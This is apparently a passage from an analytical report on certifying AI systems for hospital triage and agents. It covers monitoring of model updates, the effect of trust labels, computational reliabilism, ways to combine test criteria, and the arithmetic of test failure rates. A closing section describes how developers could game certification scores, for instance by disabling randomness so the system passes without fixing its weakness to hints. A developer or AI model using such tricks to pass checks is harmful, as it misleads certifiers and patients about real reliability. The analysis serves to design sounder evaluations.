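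None of this works if the hospital doesn't know about the change. A device may run on another company's model, which that company can update without telling the device's manufacturer. The FDA has asked what contracts or technical controls could help. It proposes that model developers voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates, but concedes that they have little incentive to do so.

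Regular monitoring can catch changes nobody announced. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours this approach because a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring follows the device as it changes. This is a better argument for monitoring than for reducing testing beforehand, since monitoring finds errors after patients have been exposed to them.

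Reviewing a sample of calls may also be slow to detect changes that make the system worse. Suppose the hospital's advice line takes 10,000 calls a month, doctors review 100 at random, and the hospital raises an alarm if they find four or more errors. At the system's usual error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If an update triples the error rate, about 300 callers get wrong advice in the first month instead of 100, but the hospital has only a 35% chance of raising the alarm that month. Rerunning a fixed set of graded cases every night would detect many such changes sooner, provided the set includes the kind of case that got worse.

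### Whether certificates improve reliance

A sound certificate is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about hypothetical uses of AI. A label raised participants' trust and their willingness to use a system, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024), however, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among participants who trusted the issuing organisation.

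Both studies measured what people said about trust. Better reliance means following right outputs more often, wrong ones less often, or both, but a label could raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a certificate makes nurses follow its advice 80% of the time instead of 60%, whether or not it is right. They now act on 180 more right outputs and 20 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if acting on a wrong output does less than nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, which is the same 90% threshold as before.

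A certificate with a precise context of use could do better. Nurses who learned from it that the system was reliable on strokes but not on ketoacidosis could follow the system's outputs more for strokes and less for ketoacidosis. An experiment to test whether they would do so would have to give people both right and wrong outputs, inside and outside the certified use, and record which ones they acted on.

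## One criterion or several

A nurse who relies on a system's advice to wait mainly needs to know how often that advice is right. Yet the FDA is considering ten groups of tests for medical devices, and Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures for agents. If one well-measured rate were enough, certificates would be cheaper to produce and easier to compare.

### The case for a proven rate of being right

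Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can believe a computer's results because the computation is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. They have in mind simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can follow and check every step of a large computation.
2. If people had to do so before believing the result, they could not justifiably believe most of the computations that science and engineering depend on.
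3. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones.
4. Evidence from outside a computation can show that it is reliable.
5. People can therefore be justified in believing its results without knowing how it reached them.

The third step comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory, *process reliabilism*. A reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make a good one next time, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another. In Goldman's theory, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, is stricter, because anyone who calls a method reliable has to give reasons. The nurse would therefore need evidence that the system is reliable, even if it were excellent.

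Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence. They give most weight to the first, verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its equations, and validation compares its results with the world. The other three are agreement between different models, a method's history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge is weak on its own, although climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have little data for validation. A language model has no equations for triage to verify, so validation matters even more for it.

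Agreement between models has limits as evidence. In one example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when cases would peak, though one tracked individuals and the other tracked movement between regions. Both used the same initial conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, make a related argument about regulation:

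1. Explanations of complex systems are often unreliable, and a convincing one can make people trust a wrong recommendation.
2. Making an accurate system explainable can reduce its accuracy, delay its release or cost too much.
3. Validation checks what a system produces, so testers can do it without understanding how the system works.
4. Where errors are costly, reliable outputs are crucial to limiting the risk.
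5. Regulators should therefore make validation central and not depend mainly on explanations.

They sort systems into four groups:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | Simple models, such as a linear regression for managing stock | Many deep-learning systems |
| Not validated | Systems fit for exploration and supervised trials | Systems that need strict controls, or sometimes a ban |

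The argument is most persuasive when the nurse has to choose between a validated system that nobody can explain and an explainable one that nobody has validated. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call explanation complementary and want developers to invest in it where the cost is reasonable. Their idea of validation includes consistency and robustness as well as accuracy.

Both arguments support relying on some outputs that nobody can explain. Neither shows that a single measured rate is enough.

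### What a single rate can miss

A success rate describes performance under the conditions in which it was measured. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself soon after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked properly on Ariane 4 (Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). Ariane 5 followed a different flight path, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the software could store. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, but engineers could have found it by comparing the software's limits with the new flight path.

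Even when conditions stay the same, it may be unclear which rate applies. Tonight's advice is triage advice, advice to a person with diabetes, and advice to a person with diabetes who is vomiting. The system may be right at a different rate in each group. The narrowest group contains only this one output, so its rate is 100% if the advice is right and 0% if it is wrong. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Dutant and Olsson (2013) argue in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that a statistical approach either gives no definite answer or makes "reliable" mean the same as "true". A certifier can avoid the problem by fixing the context of use before testing, but a developer who chose the context could pick whichever group gave the best figure.

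A system that is usually right can also make a disastrous error. Durán reports Paul Humphreys, a philosopher, as objecting that people should stop calling a system reliable after one sufficiently serious mistake, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, however rare such mistakes are. Counting harm as well as frequency answers part of this objection. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, but that mistake does 10,000 times as much harm as a right output does good, relying on the system does more harm than good even though 99.9% of its outputs are right.

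Durán replies that a serious mistake may be bad luck. He suggests running the system again under similar conditions and treating the fault as systematic if the same error returns. This works less well for a language model. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question in 5% of runs, a single rerun will miss the problem 95% of the time, even though the 5% rate is a stable property of the model.

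When errors are systematic, Durán looks for inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. His example of missing evidence is NarxCare, software that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her records included prescriptions for her pets. High overall accuracy could not have prevented this error, but checking whose prescriptions were in the records could have. Durán therefore defends reliabilism by asking for more than a high accuracy rate.

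A rate may also partly reflect how the answers were elicited, if testers always asked neutral questions or always listed the options in one order. An overall rate doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and all 10 concern the 50 callers with diabetes. It is right 99% of the time but wrong for one in five of those callers. They bear all the harm, even though the hospital gets most of the benefit in free beds.

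In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that reliability belongs to the user and the system together. In one of their examples, a rescue robot maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. An officer who knows when to distrust the map could still use it reliably. A certificate would therefore have to cover the officers' training as well as the robot.

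Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate rises with the moral stakes. They use a well-known example of someone who sees a long queue at a bank on Friday and plans to return on Saturday, remembering that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say the person knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would mean disaster, they might say the person needs to check. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge, but a certifier needn't settle this, because either way the probability needed for acting rises with the possible loss.

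Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give certifiers a *construction model*, which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. This brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly names the need to consider a system's internal features as one of three major challenges to the theory.

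Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, hold that a system's reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting. For example, a treatment also has to suit what the patient wants, and a doctor can't tell that from the system's accuracy.

### Four ways to combine criteria

A *single-score standard* uses only one measure. An institution that adopts several criteria has to decide how to combine them. A *compensatory standard* adds or averages scores, so strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. A *conjunctive standard* sets a minimum for every criterion, and a system that misses any of them fails. A *tiered standard* has several levels of permitted use, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

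Suppose a triage system gets these invented results:

| Criterion | Result | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait is right after a neutral question | 99% | 99% |
| Repeated runs agree | 97% | 95% |
| Right answers survive neutral rewording | 96% | 95% |
| Right answers survive a wrong hint from the nurse | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers change after a decisive test result | 93% | 90% |

The verdict depends on the standard:

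| Standard | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score | At least 99% of advice to wait is right | Certify |
| Compensatory | The five results average at least 90% | Certify, with an average of 91% |
| Conjunctive | Every result reaches its minimum | Refuse |
| Tiered | The first two minimums for nurses who fill in a fixed form; all five for nurses who type freely | Certify for the fixed form only |

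The first two standards agree here, but they can disagree. If only 96% of the advice to wait were right, the system would fail the single-score standard and still pass the compensatory one, with an average of 90.4%. The average also depends on the weights. Counting resistance to hints twice lowers it to 87.5%, and the system fails the compensatory standard.

The tiered verdict is most useful to this hospital. Refusing the system would waste its accuracy on neutral questions, while certifying it for free text would expose callers to its weakness. A fixed form leaves no room for the nurse's opinion. The testers would still have to run the first two tests with the form itself, and the hospital would have to make sure nurses used it.

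Rabanser and colleagues combine two of these approaches. They leave safety out of their average score and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. Their reason is that an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity of violations),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99. If its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability were 0.80 each, including safety would raise its average to 0.85, so the agent would look better because of the one measure that might disqualify it.

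Scoring safety separately still leaves a trade-off within the safety score, which combines how often violations occur with how severe they are. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic, which is a reason to set a separate limit on serious violations.

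Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone, which is a reason to certify in tiers.

### What each extra test costs

Every added test gives a sound output another chance to fail. Suppose each of five tests wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs. If the tests are independent, a standard that requires passing all five will reject 23% of sound outputs (1 − 0.95⁵).

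In return, the standard catches more bad outputs. If a bad output has a 40% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing all five (0.4⁵). If every bad output that passes one test also passes the others, the chance stays at 40%.

Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are right and 200 are wrong. Each test still passes 95% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, but 60 of the wrong ones reflect misconceptions so stable that they pass every test. The other 140 pass any given test one time in seven. The table compares this with fully independent tests:

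| Tests required | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted, independent tests | Wrong outputs accepted, 60 stable mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 722 | 32 | 63 |
| 3 | 686 | 13 | 60 |
| 5 | 619 | 2 | 60 |

With independent tests, the share of accepted outputs that are right rises from 90.5% after one test to 99.7% after five. With the stable mistakes, the share reaches 92.0% after two tests and then falls to 91.2% after five, because the later tests catch almost no additional wrong outputs but each rejects another 5% of the remaining right ones. Another test helps only if, among the outputs that have passed so far, the right ones are more likely to pass it than the wrong ones. After two tests, 96% of the remaining wrong outputs would pass the third, compared with 95% of the right ones.

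When Zhang, Gondara and Novikova altered finance questions, more than half of the wrong answers persisted through every change. A hospital would therefore gain more from a test with different weaknesses, such as a blood ketone reading, than from paraphrasing the question a fifth time.

Whether it is worth rejecting 23% of sound outputs depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If it does as much harm as a right output does good (an amount *B*), requiring one test gives a net benefit of 760*B* − 80*B*, or 680*B*, and requiring five independent tests gives 617*B*. If a wrong output does 99 times as much harm, requiring one test leads to a net loss of 7,160*B*, while requiring five leads to a net gain of about 420*B*.

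The certifier could make each test more lenient, but more bad outputs would then probably pass. To reject only 5% of sound outputs overall, a certifier using five independent tests would have to set each one to reject no more than about 1% of them.

This arithmetic applies when several tests all check whether an output is right. But some criteria matter for their own sake, such as treating two customers with the same refund claim alike. A certifier shouldn't drop such a criterion just because it correlates with another.

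### Whether the form of a standard changes decisions

Courts provide some evidence on whether to use one criterion or several. Of the two main tests for admitting expert testimony, *Frye* has one criterion and *Daubert* has several. Federal courts use *Daubert*, but states can choose their own test, so researchers can compare the two.

A defendant sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court (*removal*). If defendants thought *Daubert* was better at keeping out the other side's experts, they would have more reason to remove cases from states that use *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon (2005) used this idea in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, with federal and state data that included the New York and Connecticut courts. They concluded that a state's choice between the two standards makes no difference in tort cases (claims for injury and similar harms).

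Helland and Klick (2012), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, studied the experts whom parties hired for civil cases in state courts. They found very little evidence that adopting *Daubert* changed the experts' observable characteristics, even in product liability cases, where complaints about poor expert evidence were common. This conflicts with a later analysis, which found that adopting *Daubert* does affect removal rates.

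These studies don't measure whether judges made better decisions. Removal reflects what litigants expect, and an expert's observable characteristics only roughly indicate the quality of the testimony. *Daubert* may also have made judges everywhere more alert to unreliable science, including those who still apply *Frye*. In that case, a comparison between states would miss much of its effect.

The results give reason to doubt that adding "consider the prompt" to a list of factors would change many rulings, because a judge who can weigh them freely may reach the same decision as before. The results are weaker evidence about numerical minimums, which leave judges less discretion. For example, the hypothetical triage system fails the conjunctive standard whoever applies it, because its 70% is below the required 90%.

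### Training towards the test

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the failures those scores are meant to detect. A single target is the easiest to train towards. If a certificate depends only on accuracy on neutral questions, making the system resist hints does not help a developer earn it.

A single score can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Durán describes a neural network that was meant to identify criminals from their faces and was about 95% accurate. The researchers claimed to have found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". But the accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test databases, with no account of what makes someone a criminal. Requiring scientific grounds would have exposed this weakness.

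With a compensatory standard, developers can improve whichever score is easiest to raise. Suppose the invented triage system kept only 63% of its right answers after a wrong hint. Its average would be 89.6%, just short of a pass. Turning off the randomness would raise agreement between runs from 97% to 100% and the average to 90.2%. The system would now pass, although a nurse who gave a wrong hint would be no better protected.

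A conjunctive standard prevents that trick, but a long list of criteria can be easier to satisfy on paper. Developers may choose an undemanding test for each item, and an auditor with 50 items has less time for each. Retakes can also undermine the standard. A bad system with a 40% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 1% chance of passing them all on the first attempt. If it can retake only the tests it failed, with up to three attempts at each, that chance rises to 30%. If it must retake all five after any failure, its chance of passing within three attempts is only 3%.

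Fresh test cases make it harder to train towards the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of tasks, for example by renaming fields, reordering responses or introducing faults. A certifier of triage systems could publish the criteria and minimums but write new cases and hints for each attempt. Developers would then know what to improve but not which answers to train into the system.
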